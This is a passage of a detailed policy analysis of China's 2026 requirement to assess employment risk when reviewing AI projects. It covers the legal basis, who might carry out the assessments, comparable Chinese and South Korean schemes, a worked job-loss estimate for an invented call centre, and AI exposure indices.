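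The authority could also use the assessment to delay its decision. It normally has 20 working days to decide on an application and can extend this by 10, but under Article 45, the time for an expert review that the law requires doesn't count. The authority could describe the assessment as part of such a review. The company could answer that no law requires an employment-risk assessment, so the time spent on it still counts. The company seems to have the better argument, but many firms would rather wait a month than quarrel with the officials who regulate them.

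### A project that the government pays for

Many AI application-scenario projects are public, and an unfavourable assessment could have the most effect on these. The State Council's Government Investment Regulation, in force since July 2019, covers projects in which officials spend budget money on construction, expansion or technical upgrading. The sponsor usually submits a project proposal, then a feasibility study, then a preliminary design. The investment authority, typically a development and reform department, approves or rejects each.

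The feasibility study is the natural place for an employment-risk assessment, because at this stage the authority must consider the project's social benefits as well as its technical and economic merits. If a project is very large or has a major effect on society, the authority must base its decision on outside evaluation, public participation, expert discussion and a risk assessment. The regulation does not mention jobs, but it could easily be read to include them.

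Suppose a city wants to spend 80 million yuan on an AI system for its public-service hotline, which employs 600 people, and the assessors find that 450 posts would disappear within two years. The investment authority could reject the feasibility study if it gave written reasons, send the study back and ask for a slower timetable, or approve the project on condition that the city offers the operators other work. The Administrative Licensing Law would hardly limit these choices, because Article 3 exempts approvals that one state body gives to another on matters such as finance, and here the government would in effect be deciding how to spend its own money.

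Some public AI projects involve no construction, so the city buys a service through a tender. The experts who compare the bids also conduct a 评审. They may apply only the criteria in the tender documents, so a city would have to make jobs a criterion before the bids came in. An assessment done after that couldn't lawfully change who wins. The city could still cancel the purchase if procurement law allowed it to, or choose a system that keeps more of its staff.

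### Private investment: approval or filing

A 2016 State Council regulation divides private companies' fixed-asset investments into two groups. Those that affect national security, the national distribution of major industries, strategic resources or major public interests need approval (核准), and the government publishes a catalogue of them. All others need only filing (备案).

Under the catalogue's 2016 edition, a company that wants to build a container terminal needs approval from the provincial government. The Market Access Negative List incorporates the catalogue, so a highly automated terminal would probably count as a project in the market-access field. After the company applies, the authority may commission an outside evaluation. The time this takes does not count toward the authority's time limit. The obvious time to assess the risk to dockworkers' jobs is during this evaluation.

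The regulation allows the authority to consider only whether the project would endanger national security, whether it complies with development plans, technical standards and industrial policy, whether it uses resources sensibly, and whether it would harm major public interests. An official who wanted to refuse a terminal because of job losses would have to argue that the losses conflict with industrial policy or harm major public interests. That argument might work for a port that supports half a town, but it would be much harder to make in Shanghai. More likely, the authority would ask the company to revise its plans, perhaps by introducing the automated cranes over several years, and the company would agree because it wanted the approval.

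To file a project, the company uses an online platform before construction starts to report who it is, what it plans to build and where, how much it will invest, and that the project complies with industrial policy. The filing is complete once the authority has received all this information. Officials do not evaluate the project's merits, so there is no review during which an assessment could take place "simultaneously".

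The garment factory that replaces 400 of its 1,000 workers with AI-guided robots would normally take this route, if its investment needs filing at all. Officials could assess the project "in light of actual conditions" under the last sentence of point 7, but they couldn't refuse the filing even if they found that the town faced serious unemployment. They could offer the owner a subsidy to retrain workers, or withhold one they would otherwise have given. Local governments also have less formal influence, for example over land and bank credit, but an official who used it to block a lawful investment would be acting outside the filing system.

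Officials who review entries to an official scenario programme have wide discretion over what they reward, so an applicant could easily miss out on a place because of a bad assessment. It would lose publicity, perhaps some money, and sometimes access it needs, such as to a stretch of public road. A retailer that only wanted to use AI on its own customer-service lines could still go ahead without a place.

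The assessment therefore has the most influence when the state sponsors a project, buys it or judges it in a competition, and hardly any when a private company automates its own workplace at its own expense. This difference results more from investment law than from anything the drafters decided in October, and they may have assumed it.

### The June plan and investment approval

The State Council's five-year employment plan of June 2026 comes closest in Chinese policy to linking jobs with approval. Caixin Global reports that the plan's employment-impact assessments will serve as "a critical reference for investment approvals". Ouyang Jun, the professor who warned of conflicts with other policy goals, also thought the mechanism confirmed employment's priority in economic policy as a whole.

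A reference is something officials weigh, so they may approve a project that creates few jobs if it has other advantages, or reject one that creates thousands for environmental reasons. The provision will probably matter most when two projects compete for the same money. It fits government-funded projects well and privately funded projects that need approval fairly well, within the grounds that the 2016 regulation allows. It can have little effect on projects that only require filing, because officials make no approval decision on them.

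The June provision covers the general employment-impact assessment of major projects, so it can't be assumed to apply to point 7. The State Council specified in June what officials should do with the result, but the General Office didn't do so in October, although its drafters must have known the plan issued only four months earlier. They may have wanted to give the AI assessment a weaker role, or they may have thought the matter settled, at least for AI projects big enough to count as "major". The wording fits both explanations. Which one is right makes little difference for a large, publicly funded AI project, because officials will have to consider employment under the June plan anyway.

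### Whom does point 7 bind?

Five days after the guidelines were published, Zhang Ying gave the fullest legal reading of them so far. Zhang considers the sentence about assessment during review the most significant in the document. In Zhang's view, it creates neither a legal duty for companies nor a separate licence, but later rules could turn the assessment into a real checkpoint because it is part of the review. Zhang classes the guidelines as an administrative normative document, which ranks below laws and administrative regulations. Such a document guides officials internally, influences where public money goes, and may show judges what policy favours.

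Point 7 doesn't require any company to submit a forecast, hire an assessor or wait for a result. In point 13, by contrast, officials are to make employers respect workers' rights "according to law" (依法), and to deal "according to law" with those who use algorithms to discriminate. This phrase refers to existing statutes that officials can enforce. Point 7 doesn't use it, presumably because there is no statute on employment-risk assessment to refer to.

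"No binding duty" is correct for companies, but Zhang is less convincing on officials. The commentary describes the passages on labour-intensive industries, the unemployment buffer period and the assessment as encouragement or guidance. That is true of the buffer period, which companies are "encouraged" (鼓励) to try, but the sentence on assessment during review has no such qualifier. It is an instruction to subordinate bodies, so a transport bureau that ignored it would be disobeying its superiors, even though no company could breach it. Zhang's own remark about internal guidance supports this reading.

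However, the General Office set no penalty for officials who skip an assessment or companies that refuse to supply figures. It also set no date by which assessments must begin and no time limit for finishing one. A superior could still criticise an official who disobeys or hold back a promotion, as with any other instruction, but this depends on whether the superior cares.

An instruction to officials can become a practical demand on companies. An authority that has to estimate job losses will probably ask the applicant how many posts the project will replace, because nobody else knows. The applicant could refuse, but it will usually answer because it wants something from the authority. Its answer could then be used in a dispute over dismissals. Zhang reports that courts and arbitrators in Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing have ruled that introducing AI is an employer's business choice and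 doesn't by itself justify dismissing people. If a company has forecast that 300 posts will disappear, that forecast could help those 300 workers. Zhang advises companies to start keeping records now, including a statement of each AI project's effect on jobs and proof that any retraining took place.

Others have proposed placing duties directly on companies. *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* reports a plan by a delegate named Ma at the "Two Sessions", the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body. Companies that replace workers with AI on a large scale would have to assess the effects in advance. They would also have to pay for retraining and new placements if a project destroyed more jobs than it created. At the 2025 meetings, according to Lawfare, an official raised the possibility of limiting automation in certain jobs.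 The General Office adopted neither idea in point 7.

### What could an applicant do about a bad result?

Point 7 includes no procedure for contesting an assessment. Under Article 7 of the Administrative Licensing Law, which the Liyang government reproduces on its website, a licence applicant may state its case and defend itself, ask a higher authority to reconsider, sue, and claim compensation for losses caused by an unlawful decision. These general rights concern how officials handle the licence, so a company that disagreed with the forecast of job losses would probably have to wait until the authority refused its application, then argue that the refusal had no legal basis.

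In such a lawsuit, the company could also ask the court to examine the rules behind the refusal. The Administrative Litigation Law allows this for documents issued by ministries and local governments but not for those issued by the State Council, so the company probably couldn't challenge the guidelines this way. A city's own rules on the assessments would be easier to challenge, particularly if the city had made a good result a condition for a licence.

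Applicants who fail to win a subsidy or a place in a scenario programme have much weaker grounds for complaint, because nobody is entitled to either. Taxi drivers who think an assessment was too optimistic may have no remedy. Under Article 36, an authority must inform people whose major interests a licence directly affects, and they may comment. A driver would have to persuade the authority that competition from a driverless fleet directly affects the driver's major interests.

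### Could it become a real checkpoint?

Zhang Ying expects ministries and local governments to turn the assessment into a practical compliance task within one or two years. Zhang offers no example of a similar assessment that developed in this way, but the social-stability risk assessment did. It estimates how likely a large investment project is to provoke protests or other unrest. In 2012 the NDRC issued interim measures under which it would not approve a project if the assessors found a high or medium risk. It could approve a low-risk project with reliable precautions, and would then write the precautions into its reply. The measures were a departmental document and needed no new licence, because they changed the conditions for an approval the NDRC already gave.

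An NDRC document of the same kind could do this for jobs. It would cover only projects that already need approval, and private companies could object that the 2016 regulation restricts the grounds for refusal. Still, the stability assessments show that an estimate of social risk can, without a new law, decide whether a project goes ahead. But local governments have strong reasons of their own to avoid riots, and they may have less reason to block an AI project that eliminates jobs, since it may also bring investment and tax revenue.

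Officials have not always followed the legal limits on licences. Ten years after the Administrative Licensing Law took effect, Shen found that officials still often abolished some approvals openly while quietly introducing new ones. Shen doubted that the law's restrictions could solve the problem, because it stemmed from how the administration was organised. A local bureau might similarly start to demand a satisfactory jobs assessment before processing an application, despite Article 17.

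There are strong pressures in the other direction. In October, *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) described the guidelines' call for restraint in labour-intensive industries as new for such an authoritative body, but judged that the government still strongly favoured spreading AI overall. Reviewers also lack a standard for rejecting a project. Wei Qijia, a researcher at an information centre under the NDRC, came close to suggesting one when he proposed regulating displacement that is unnecessary and brings no corresponding benefit to society, according to Yicai Global. Under such a test, a city could accept robots that take over dangerous work in a mine and object to software that only cuts payroll, though most companies would argue that lower costs also benefit society.

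If the assessment becomes a condition for some licences, companies that already hold one will be better off than newcomers. Article 8 of the Administrative Licensing Law forbids officials to alter a valid licence on their own authority. They may change or withdraw it in the public interest if the underlying rules or circumstances change, but they must compensate the holder for its losses. This gives driverless-taxi operators a reason to apply soon.

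## Who carries out the assessment?

Point 7 doesn't name an assessor, and as of early December 2026 no ministry or province appears to have published a rule that does. The most likely arrangement for large projects is that the applicant estimates the job losses and a body chosen by officials checks the estimate. China already assesses the risk of protests against big investment projects in roughly this way. For smaller projects, the applicant will probably fill in a form, and whichever office runs the review will check it quickly.

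The tasks that the General Office did assign don't settle who carries out the assessments. The "relevant departments" only arrange support for displaced workers. The human-resources departments and the development and reform departments are to "strengthen coordination", which they can do without examining any projects (English wording from Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks*, 2026).

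Zhang and Fan report that "officials" are to assess the job risks, but officials could divide the work in several ways. A transport bureau that has to assess a fleet of driverless taxis could carry out its instruction by writing the forecast itself, making the operator write it, or paying a university to write it.

### What has happened since October

The Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security treats the guidelines partly as its own work. It lists them among its achievements in a progress report on the first nine months of 2026, which Guo Jun (2026) summarised in *1至9月全国城镇新增就业1052万人* on 3 November. For the next stage, the ministry promised only to implement them "fully". By contrast, it has a scheme dividing the main tasks of June's five-year employment plan among departments. A similar scheme for the guidelines would be the obvious place to name an assessor. One may exist, since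 Chinese ministries don't publish all their internal arrangements.

Judging by Zhu Yanran's report, the NDRC did not name an assessor at its press conference the same day either, but it did promise a guide to application scenarios. If the guide sorts scenarios by type, a later rule could assign the assessment of each type to a department, with ports going to transport officials and diagnostic software to health officials.

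It is early for provincial plans. If provinces move as fast as Hunan did with the "AI+" opinion, the first plan would appear in late December. It might only repeat the national wording on assessments, as Hunan's did.

The most useful official hint comes from an opinion on using AI in employment and social-security work, which four departments issued in July 2026, before the guidelines. National Business Daily's *人社部：加快建立人工智能就业影响评估体系* (2026) lists the departments as the human-resources ministry, the NDRC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the National Data Administration. They want officials to quickly build a system for assessing AI's impact on employment, and they want a regular survey of that impact, as Zhang Xiaojie (2026) reported in *打造人社人工智能重大场景，有6方面部署*. The General Office also included a special survey in task 17 of the guidelines. These plans suggest that human-resources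 officials will supply data and perhaps a method, but they don't make those officials the assessors of individual projects. The human-resources ministry did not mention individual projects when it explained the July opinion to reporters.

The July opinion would also put the ministry in an awkward position as an assessor. It came with a map of 67 detailed AI scenarios in the ministry's field, including software that checks benefit claims and assistants that help settle labour disputes. Some of these systems may do the work of clerks in social-security offices, in which case human-resources officials would be judging their own projects.

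Commentary in the state press suggests different answers. In China Youth Daily's *减缓AI替代冲击 释放就业发展新动能* (2026), Shen Wei, an associate professor at Central China Normal University, argues that anyone deciding to adopt a technology should consider which posts it affects, what skills the workers have and how hard it would be to place them elsewhere. Shen also wants the adopter to monitor staffing while the system is introduced and check afterwards how people fared. Only the adopting organisation could do much of this work, though Shen doesn't assign it to anyone. In *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), a professor at Renmin University expects the government to assess displacement and forecast the risks, so that companies and workers have early warning. This is closer to a forecast for the whole labour market than an assessment of one project.

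Zhang Ying expects guidance from the human-resources ministry and the NDRC, along with local rules, to provide the details. The two bodies may have to negotiate over who carries out the assessments, because the NDRC promotes AI while the ministry has to find work for the people AI displaces.

### Three ways to divide the work

The transport authority that reviews the 500 driverless taxis could also assess the risk to drivers. This fits the wording best, because the assessment is to take place "at the time of review" and the reviewers are the only people certain to be involved then. They have the application, can question the operator, and could begin without waiting for a new institution. They also have information that no single applicant has. A taxi authority knows how many drivers hold licences in the city and which other operators want permits, so it could assess the combined effect of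 fleets that look harmless individually.

Transport officials carrying out an assessment would know about road safety, but probably not whether a 52-year-old driver will find other work. They could ask the human-resources department. Task 16 of the guidelines would help, since it tells departments to share data on AI industries and employment.

A more serious problem is that the reviewer may want the project to go ahead. Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization collects scenario projects and nominates the best for a national selection. If it also had to assess them, a forecast of heavy job losses would hurt the chances of a project it wanted to nominate.

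The applicant could also write the assessment and have officials check it. China's environmental impact assessments work this way. The developer of a polluting project prepares a report, or hires someone to prepare it, and the environmental authority decides whether to approve it. According to *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments*, Ma Yide, the legislator and law dean who proposed company assessments at the 2026 Two Sessions, cited the environmental system as a model. Ma also wants companies to monitor the effects on employment during the project.

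A company that assesses its own project knows things that officials can't easily find out, such as which tasks its software will take over and when it plans to stop replacing people who leave. It also pays for the assessment of a project it stands to gain from. But the applicant has a strong incentive to underestimate job losses, partly because dismissed workers could use its forecast in court. Zhang Ying adds that a company may pass the assessment by calling AI-related cuts a reorganisation, and concludes that an assessment based on companies' declarations would miss much of the real reduction in staff.

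Sometimes the applicant doesn't know the answer either. The garment factory can count its own 400 jobs, but the taxi operator would have to guess what its competitors' workers earn.

Hiring an outside assessor would deal with the lack of expertise. Candidates include consultancies, universities and the research centres on AI and employment that officials are to set up within existing institutions under task 17. An economist at such a centre has no stake in the taxi fleet and could use the same method for ten cities, which would make the results comparable.

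If the applicant chooses and pays an outside consultant, the consultant's next contract depends on pleasing applicants. The city could pay instead, but it would need a budget, and point 7 provides none. An outside study also takes time, and the deadline for a licensing decision is short.

Officials can combine these arrangements, and probably should for a project that could eliminate hundreds of jobs in a town. The applicant would supply figures on its own jobs, the human-resources department would add what it knows about the local labour market, and someone with no stake in the outcome would check both. This process would be far too burdensome for a hospital's scan-reading software, where a one-page declaration would be enough as long as the reviewer could ask for more.

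### How comparable schemes divide the work

Two Chinese schemes and one South Korean scheme give some idea of what to expect, but none is a close match. China's employment assessments have mostly counted new jobs, its stability assessments are about protest, and South Korea's assessments are about government policies.

| Scheme | Who commissions it | Who assesses | Who receives the result | How often it changed a decision |
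|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local employment-impact assessments in China | Usually unspecified | In Baotou, the departments that approve projects or regulate the industry | In Baotou, the human-resources department | Unknown |
| Social-stability risk assessments in China | The sponsor commissions an analysis, and the local government designates an assessor | The designated body, sometimes with a private firm as author | The authority that approves the project | Unknown, though approval depends on the assessment |
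| Employment-impact assessments in South Korea | The labour ministry | The Korea Labor Institute and other researchers | Government agencies and the public | Unclear, though the law requires agencies to use the results |

### Chinese employment-impact assessments

Provinces and cities have had employment-impact assessments of major projects for years, at least on paper, but have mostly been vague about who is responsible for them. In 2020, Shaanxi's provincial government told officials, in *关于应对新冠肺炎疫情影响强化稳就业举措的通知*, to give weight to job creation when they approve, file or review major projects. The notice lists 评审, the word for "review" in point 7, separately from the words for approval and filing, which supports the view that 评审 means something different from both.

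The paragraph ends by listing nine provincial departments, from the development and reform commission to the local financial regulator, and every city government, each responsible "according to its duties". Since the paragraph also covers infrastructure bonds and environmental permits, a reader can't tell which of these bodies is supposed to do the assessment. An official could easily assume it was another body's job and skip it.

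Chongqing's *关于应对新冠肺炎疫情影响进一步稳定和促进就业的实施意见* (2020) was clearer about what to assess. Officials there were to judge how major industries and projects would affect the number of jobs, the conditions for employment and the risk of unemployment. The city included unemployment in the assessment four years before the Party and the State Council did in their employment-first opinion.

Baotou, an industrial city in Inner Mongolia, came closer to a working procedure in its employment plan, *包头市就业促进行动实施方案* (2025). The departments that approve major projects and those that regulate the relevant industry forecast how many workers a project will need. They pass the companies' names and requirements to the human-resources department, which can then help with recruitment. Point 7 could work in a similar way, with these departments making the estimate and sharing it with human-resources officials.

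But Baotou's forecast is about hiring. An employer that wants 800 workers for a new factory is glad to say so, and the official only has to pass the number on. The same employer would be much less willing to say how many people its new robots will replace. The plan also proposes only "exploring" an employment-impact assessment for major projects, five years after Shaanxi announced one.

No one seems to have published a count of these local assessments, or of the projects that officials refused or changed because of them. The plans assign the work so loosely that many places may well never have carried out any. Assessments under point 7 could also go undone if provinces copy its wording into their own plans and add a long list of responsible departments.

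### Social-stability risk assessments

The scheme for large investment projects divides the work much more clearly. Under the NDRC's interim measures, *重大固定资产投资项目社会稳定风险评估暂行办法* (2012), the project's sponsor first consults the people affected, lists what could cause trouble, and proposes precautions and a risk grade. The sponsor presents this work in a separate chapter of the feasibility study or the application for approval.

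The local government, or a department it chooses, then designates a body to test the sponsor's analysis. This body can use questionnaires, site visits or hearings, and it grades the project's risk. A project is high-risk if most people object strongly and large protests are possible. It is low-risk if most people support it and officials can win over the few who don't. The departments that send the project to the NDRC for approval must cover the assessment in their submission.

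Officials could assess employment risks in the same way without much redesign. For an automated container terminal, the port company would write a chapter on the dockworkers, and a body designated by the city would check it. The provincial government, which approves such terminals, would read both the chapter and the results of the check. The ease of adapting the existing process is the main reason to expect large projects to combine self-assessment with official checking.

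Local rules don't always keep the sponsor and the assessor separate. Under Chongqing's 2012 version of the measures, the sponsor commissions the firm that drafts its feasibility study or application to carry out the stability assessment too. That firm's main job is to show that the project makes sense, so it has little reason to find that the project will cause unrest.

Chongqing's rules do improve on point 7 in one respect, because they set thresholds that an official can check before anyone has assessed the risk of unrest. For example, a project needs an assessment if it would expropriate the homes of at least 100 households or resettle more than 500 people. AI projects could have a similar threshold, based on the number of people who now do the work that the system would take over.

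Private firms write at least some stability risk assessments. In May 2026 a Xi'an consultancy with 23 staff, including four registered consulting engineers, produced one for a rice-industry project in Guangxi. In Liaoning a geographic-information company wrote the assessment for a compulsory land purchase, *新宾满族自治县2023年度第2批次建设用地土地征收社会稳定风险评估报告* by Pan, Jiang and Zheng (2023). Two examples don't show how common this is, or that the work was bad. But engineering and mapping firms are not obvious experts on public anger, and similar firms would be natural bidders for employment-risk assessments.

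To make the reports easier to check, Fujian's development and reform commission requires them to state who designated the assessing body, how its members divided the work, and which departments, experts and residents took part (*项目社会稳定风险评估报告内容深度要求*). The assessor also judges whether the sponsor's survey was truthful and reached a representative range of people, and can ask for more fieldwork. A similar rule would be easy to adopt for AI projects. A report on a driverless fleet, for example, would then have to state whether anyone had consulted taxi drivers.

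Since 2019, government projects and private projects that need approval have required the assessment report and an official opinion on it before they can be approved, according to the explanatory note to an industry drafting standard, *社会稳定风险评估文件（分析篇章、评估报告）编写规范* (2023). The drafters say the scheme had produced good results over more than a decade but still lacked a common format, so an industry association was writing one in place of the NDRC. They had an interest in praising a procedure for which they were writing the standard, but a conference paper, *Research on the Problem of Social Stability Risk Assessment for Major Projects* (2019), also reports some successes along with many problems.

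There seems to be no national figure for how many projects the assessments have stopped. Such a figure would be hard to interpret because a sponsor that expects trouble may move a waste incinerator or offer more compensation before it applies, and nobody would count that as a refusal.

Another difficulty is that the sponsor proposes a grade for the risk that will remain *after* its precautions are in place, and Fujian's assessors also settle the final grade on that basis. The NDRC won't approve a medium-risk or high-risk project, so everyone involved knows that the grade has to be low. Some sponsors probably improved their projects to get that grade, but others may have changed only their reports. An employment-risk assessment would also encourage sponsors to change only the report, because a project that eliminates 400 jobs could be graded low-risk on a promise to retrain the workers, before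 any of them had been retrained.

### South Korea's research model

In South Korea, researchers carry out employment-impact assessments. The legislature created a legal basis for them in 2009 by amending the Framework Act on Employment Policy, as Yoon (2010) explains in *고용영향평가제도의 안착을 기대하며*. The head of a ministry or local government can request an assessment of a policy, or the Employment Policy Council, an official deliberative body, can select a policy for assessment. The law requires the government to reflect the results when it makes and carries out the policy.

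South Korea's Ministry of Employment and Labor commissions employment impact assessments, and the Korea Labor Institute, a government-funded research body, has a centre for them. For a 2014 study of youth employment measures, *청년고용대책 고용영향평가 현장점검 보고서*, a team of six from the institute reviewed press coverage, made site checks and held focus groups. This is much more work than a reviewer in a Chinese transport bureau could do while processing an application.

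Other institutes contribute too. In December 2021 the Ministry of Employment and Labor and the Korea Labor Institute (2021) scheduled a public livestream of that year's results. The programme included a talk by a researcher from the Korea Information Society Development Institute on how promoting the AI economy would affect employment, with an academic from Sungkyunkwan University as discussant. Forecasters who have to defend their numbers in public have good reason to be careful with them. In China the General Office has not decided who may see an employment-risk assessment, so affected workers, such as taxi drivers, might never learn that one existed.

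Korean researchers assessed only six programmes in 2010, including support for regional industries and for attracting foreign investors, and the ministry planned to cover 15 in 2011, according to the Korea Labor Institute's *고용영향평가제도의 개선방향* (2011). Most of the 508 scenarios in Shenzhen's Bao'an district probably threaten few jobs, but if only one in ten needed a study, the district would have to commission about 50. A Chinese city could perhaps afford this kind of research for a port, a large taxi fleet, or a whole class of similar projects at once.

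The Korean scheme also avoids the conflict of interest that makes self-assessment so unreliable. It covers government policies, so no company is waiting for a permit or worrying about how the forecast might be used in court. The ministry does commission studies of the government's own programmes, which creates a milder conflict, but the researchers don't depend on an applicant for their fee.

It is unclear how often the results changed a policy. The institute has taken an interest in the question, and a report by Park, Lee and colleagues (2019) covers how assessments are used in policy and how their effects are verified. Even a high rate of use would be hard to interpret, because an agency can "reflect" a forecast by adding a training course to a programme it would have adopted anyway.

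## How can a project's effect on jobs be estimated?

The General Office prescribed no method for employment-risk assessments and set no threshold for a "relatively large" shock. An assessor has to work out how many posts will remain once the AI system is running, how many of the present staff will have left by then anyway, and how easily the rest could find other work. The basic arithmetic is simple, but finding trustworthy numbers is much harder. National estimates, such as the often-repeated 70 million Chinese jobs at risk, are little help in assessing a single port or call centre. The most useful figures are usually in the company's own staff records and trial results.

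### The arithmetic for an invented call centre

Suppose a call centre employs 1,000 people and wants to install an AI system that answers customers. An assessor would need seven figures.

| Input | Invented value | Where an assessor could look |
|---|---|---|
| Posts affected | 1,000 | Payroll |
| Share of the work that AI takes over | 50 per cent | A trial at the centre, or results from similar centres |
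| Growth in demand | 10 per cent by the end of the rollout | Past call volumes and signed contracts |
| Speed of the rollout | Two years or six months | The project plan |
| Normal staff turnover | 20 per cent a year | Personnel records |
| Posts created | 40 | The project plan and hiring budget |
| Chance that displaced workers find other work | Varies from town to town | Local vacancies, and how earlier jobseekers fared |

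The growth in demand raises the workload to what 1,100 people would handle today. AI does half of that work, so the company needs 550 posts, 450 fewer than now. The number of people who lose their jobs can be smaller, because some staff leave every year and the company stops replacing them.

If the rollout takes two years, 360 people leave anyway, which reduces the staff from 1,000 to 800 after one year and 640 after two, without any dismissals. The centre then has 550 posts, so 90 people are surplus. If 40 of them move into new posts, perhaps checking the system's answers, 50 still need work elsewhere. If the rollout takes six months, only about 106 people leave in time. About 344 are then surplus, and about 304 still need work elsewhere after the new posts are filled.

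| | Two-year rollout | Six-month rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Posts lost | 450 | 450 |
| Vacancies that never open, because the company doesn't replace leavers | 360 | About 106 |
| Staff without a post | 90 | About 344 |
| Staff who move into new posts | 40 | 40 |
| People still to place | 50 | About 304 |

"Job losses" can refer to several of these rows. A post is lost when the position no longer exists, even if nobody was dismissed. The number of dismissals is at most the number of people still to place, and could be lower if the company keeps some of them on. A vacancy that never opens harms somebody who would have applied for it. For the slow rollout, the company could report 50 job losses and a trade union 450, and both would be telling the truth. At either speed, 450 posts are gone for future applicants, such as next year's graduates. With the slow rollout, four-fifths of the loss falls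 on people who never worked at the centre and will probably never know about it.

Even 450 may be too low, depending on the comparison. Without AI, the growing centre would have needed 1,100 people, 550 more than it needs with AI. But some of the extra demand may exist only because AI made the service cheaper. An assessor should at least state which comparison the figure is based on.

Vacancies that never open matter a great deal in China because many companies seem to prefer reducing staff gradually. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and attrition rather than a single mass layoff, according to a Reuters report published by The Manila Times as *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption* (2026). He Shujing, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, told Reuters that large companies would need to hire less but would be cautious about cutting staff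 directly.

Some firms dismiss people quickly. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, 2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later, he and about 160 colleagues lost their jobs.

### How wrong can the estimate be?

The estimate for the call centre depends heavily on the share of work that AI takes over. If the true share is 40 per cent rather than 50, the centre needs 660 people after two years and has only 640 left, so it has to recruit. If the share is 60 per cent, 200 people are surplus and 160 remain to place. An error of ten percentage points either way, which would be easy to make before a system has run at full scale, could therefore change the number of people left to place to zero or to 160. Reporting a range would be more honest than reporting a single number, especially as an applicant who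 wanted a low forecast could pick 40 per cent without obviously lying.

The share of calls that AI answers may also be larger than the share of work it takes over, because it will probably handle simple calls first, such as questions about a delivery date, and leave long complaints to staff. If AI answers half of the calls but those calls take up only 30 per cent of staff time, the centre still needs 770 people.

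Some evidence for this effect comes from telephone marketing. Jia and colleagues (2024) found that when AI dealt with the easy customers, the remaining work became more complex and the most skilled salespeople benefited, according to *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, 2026), a Peking University review of research on AI, work and inequality. An assessor who assumed that the remaining calls were average would overestimate the job losses and underestimate the skill the remaining jobs require.

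Turnover can change during the project, although the company's years of records make it look like the most solid input. With turnover of 10 per cent instead of 20, the two-year rollout leaves 220 people to place rather than 50. Staff may well stay when other employers aren't hiring, which is when displacement does the most damage. They may also leave faster once they hear about the AI system, and those with the best prospects will probably go first, so those who remain could be harder to place than the average employee.

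The company has more control over the speed of the rollout than over any other input. At 20 per cent turnover, a rollout of about two years and eight months would leave no surplus staff, even without the 40 new posts. The timetable may therefore be the most useful document to check if an assessor has time for only one.

A fleet of driverless taxis needs a different calculation, because most of the affected drivers are not on the operator's payroll. The assessor would have to start with the number of trips the fleet will make and estimate how many would otherwise have been taken in a taxi with a driver. Drivers might first see their earnings fall. If 10,000 drivers each lost 5% of their fares, the total loss would equal the fares of 500 drivers, even though perhaps none of them would stop driving. A count of jobs would miss this loss, so for taxis and other gig work the assessment should also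 estimate the effect on income.

### Exposure indices

An assessor without trial results might turn to an exposure index, which rates how much of an occupation's work AI could technically do. Researchers usually break each occupation into tasks. They then ask experts, workers or an AI model to score each task, and combine the scores for the whole occupation.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, produces the main global index and revised it in 2025 with a Polish research institute. For *Generative AI and jobs*, the researchers sampled 2,861 of the 29,753 tasks in Poland's occupational classification. They asked 1,640 working people how far AI could automate those tasks and collected 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task. They then compared the ratings with the views of a smaller group of international experts, who held several rounds of discussion.

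*Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25 per cent of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, but only 3.3 per cent are in the most exposed of its four categories. Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* reports that the exposed share rises from 11 per cent of jobs in low-income countries to 34 per cent in rich ones. China lies between those two groups, so neither figure can be used for it. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026), a newer study for the ILO, also finds less exposure to automation in developing economies and shows that internet access affects who feels the impact.

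Exposure indices show what AI could do with today's tasks, but not whether a company will buy an AI system, whether the system costs less than the workers, or whether lower prices will bring in enough customers to keep everyone busy. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), a research brief, advises governments not to use the indices to forecast job losses.

Low exposure can be misleading too. The ILO gives the example of typewriter mechanics, whose work was never automated. They lost their jobs because offices switched to computers and no longer needed typewriters repaired.

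The indices also differ in which workers they show as most exposed. The ILO's researchers compared seven of them using American wages. Scores on an index from 2017 tended to be higher for low-paid occupations, with a correlation of −0.56 between exposure and pay. The correlation was +0.54 for another index, which rates how closely AI's abilities match those an occupation requires. An official who wanted to show that a project threatened few jobs could choose an index that gave that result.

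In a July 2026 report, researchers at ShanghaiTech University used about 743 million records of online job advertisements in China from 2022 to April 2026. They extracted 65,200 duties and requirements and had a language model, GPT-5.5, score each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, customer-service agents scored 0.50 for exposure to AI and 0.41 for "human complementarity", which measures how much the work depends on human judgment, responsibility and difficult conversations. These scores put them in the group under the most pressure from AI.

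The university's researchers treat exposure as a theoretical upper limit, so the 0.50 is a maximum for the call centre's "share of the work that AI takes over" rather than an estimate of it. The score also averages very different jobs, since an agent who reads out delivery dates may have the same title as one who calms angry customers.

Java programmers are an example of how loosely exposure and harm are connected. Their exposure score was 0.64, well above that of customer-service agents, and their share of all job advertisements fell by 0.24 percentage points between late 2023 and early 2026. But their advertised pay rose by 14.8 per cent. Perhaps employers wanted fewer but better programmers, or AI made each programmer more valuable. An assessor can't distinguish between these explanations from the exposure score alone.

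### Where the 70 million figure comes from

The best-known estimate for China comes from the American bank Citi. In Citi's *China's AI-Driven New Economy* (2026), a podcast from April, its chief China economist Xiangrong Yu put about 30 per cent of Chinese employment in the highly exposed group. He estimated that 9.6 per cent, or around 70 million jobs, could be at risk of displacement. China has well over 700 million workers, so these two numbers match only if he meant 9.6 per cent of all jobs. His wording could suggest 9.6 per cent of the exposed jobs, but that would be only about 21 million. The Manila Times reported that the bank put the risk at 13.6 per cent for workers in their twenties.

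The 70 million figure has also been linked to Workers' Daily, the newspaper of China's official trade union federation. Its editorial of 11 June 2026, *As the AI Wave Rolls In* (Zhang, 2026), called for updated labour law and better rules on algorithms. *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* (Stanciuc, 2026), a report on the editorial, mentioned the figure but attributed it to Citigroup. It is therefore the bank's estimate, not a second piece of evidence.

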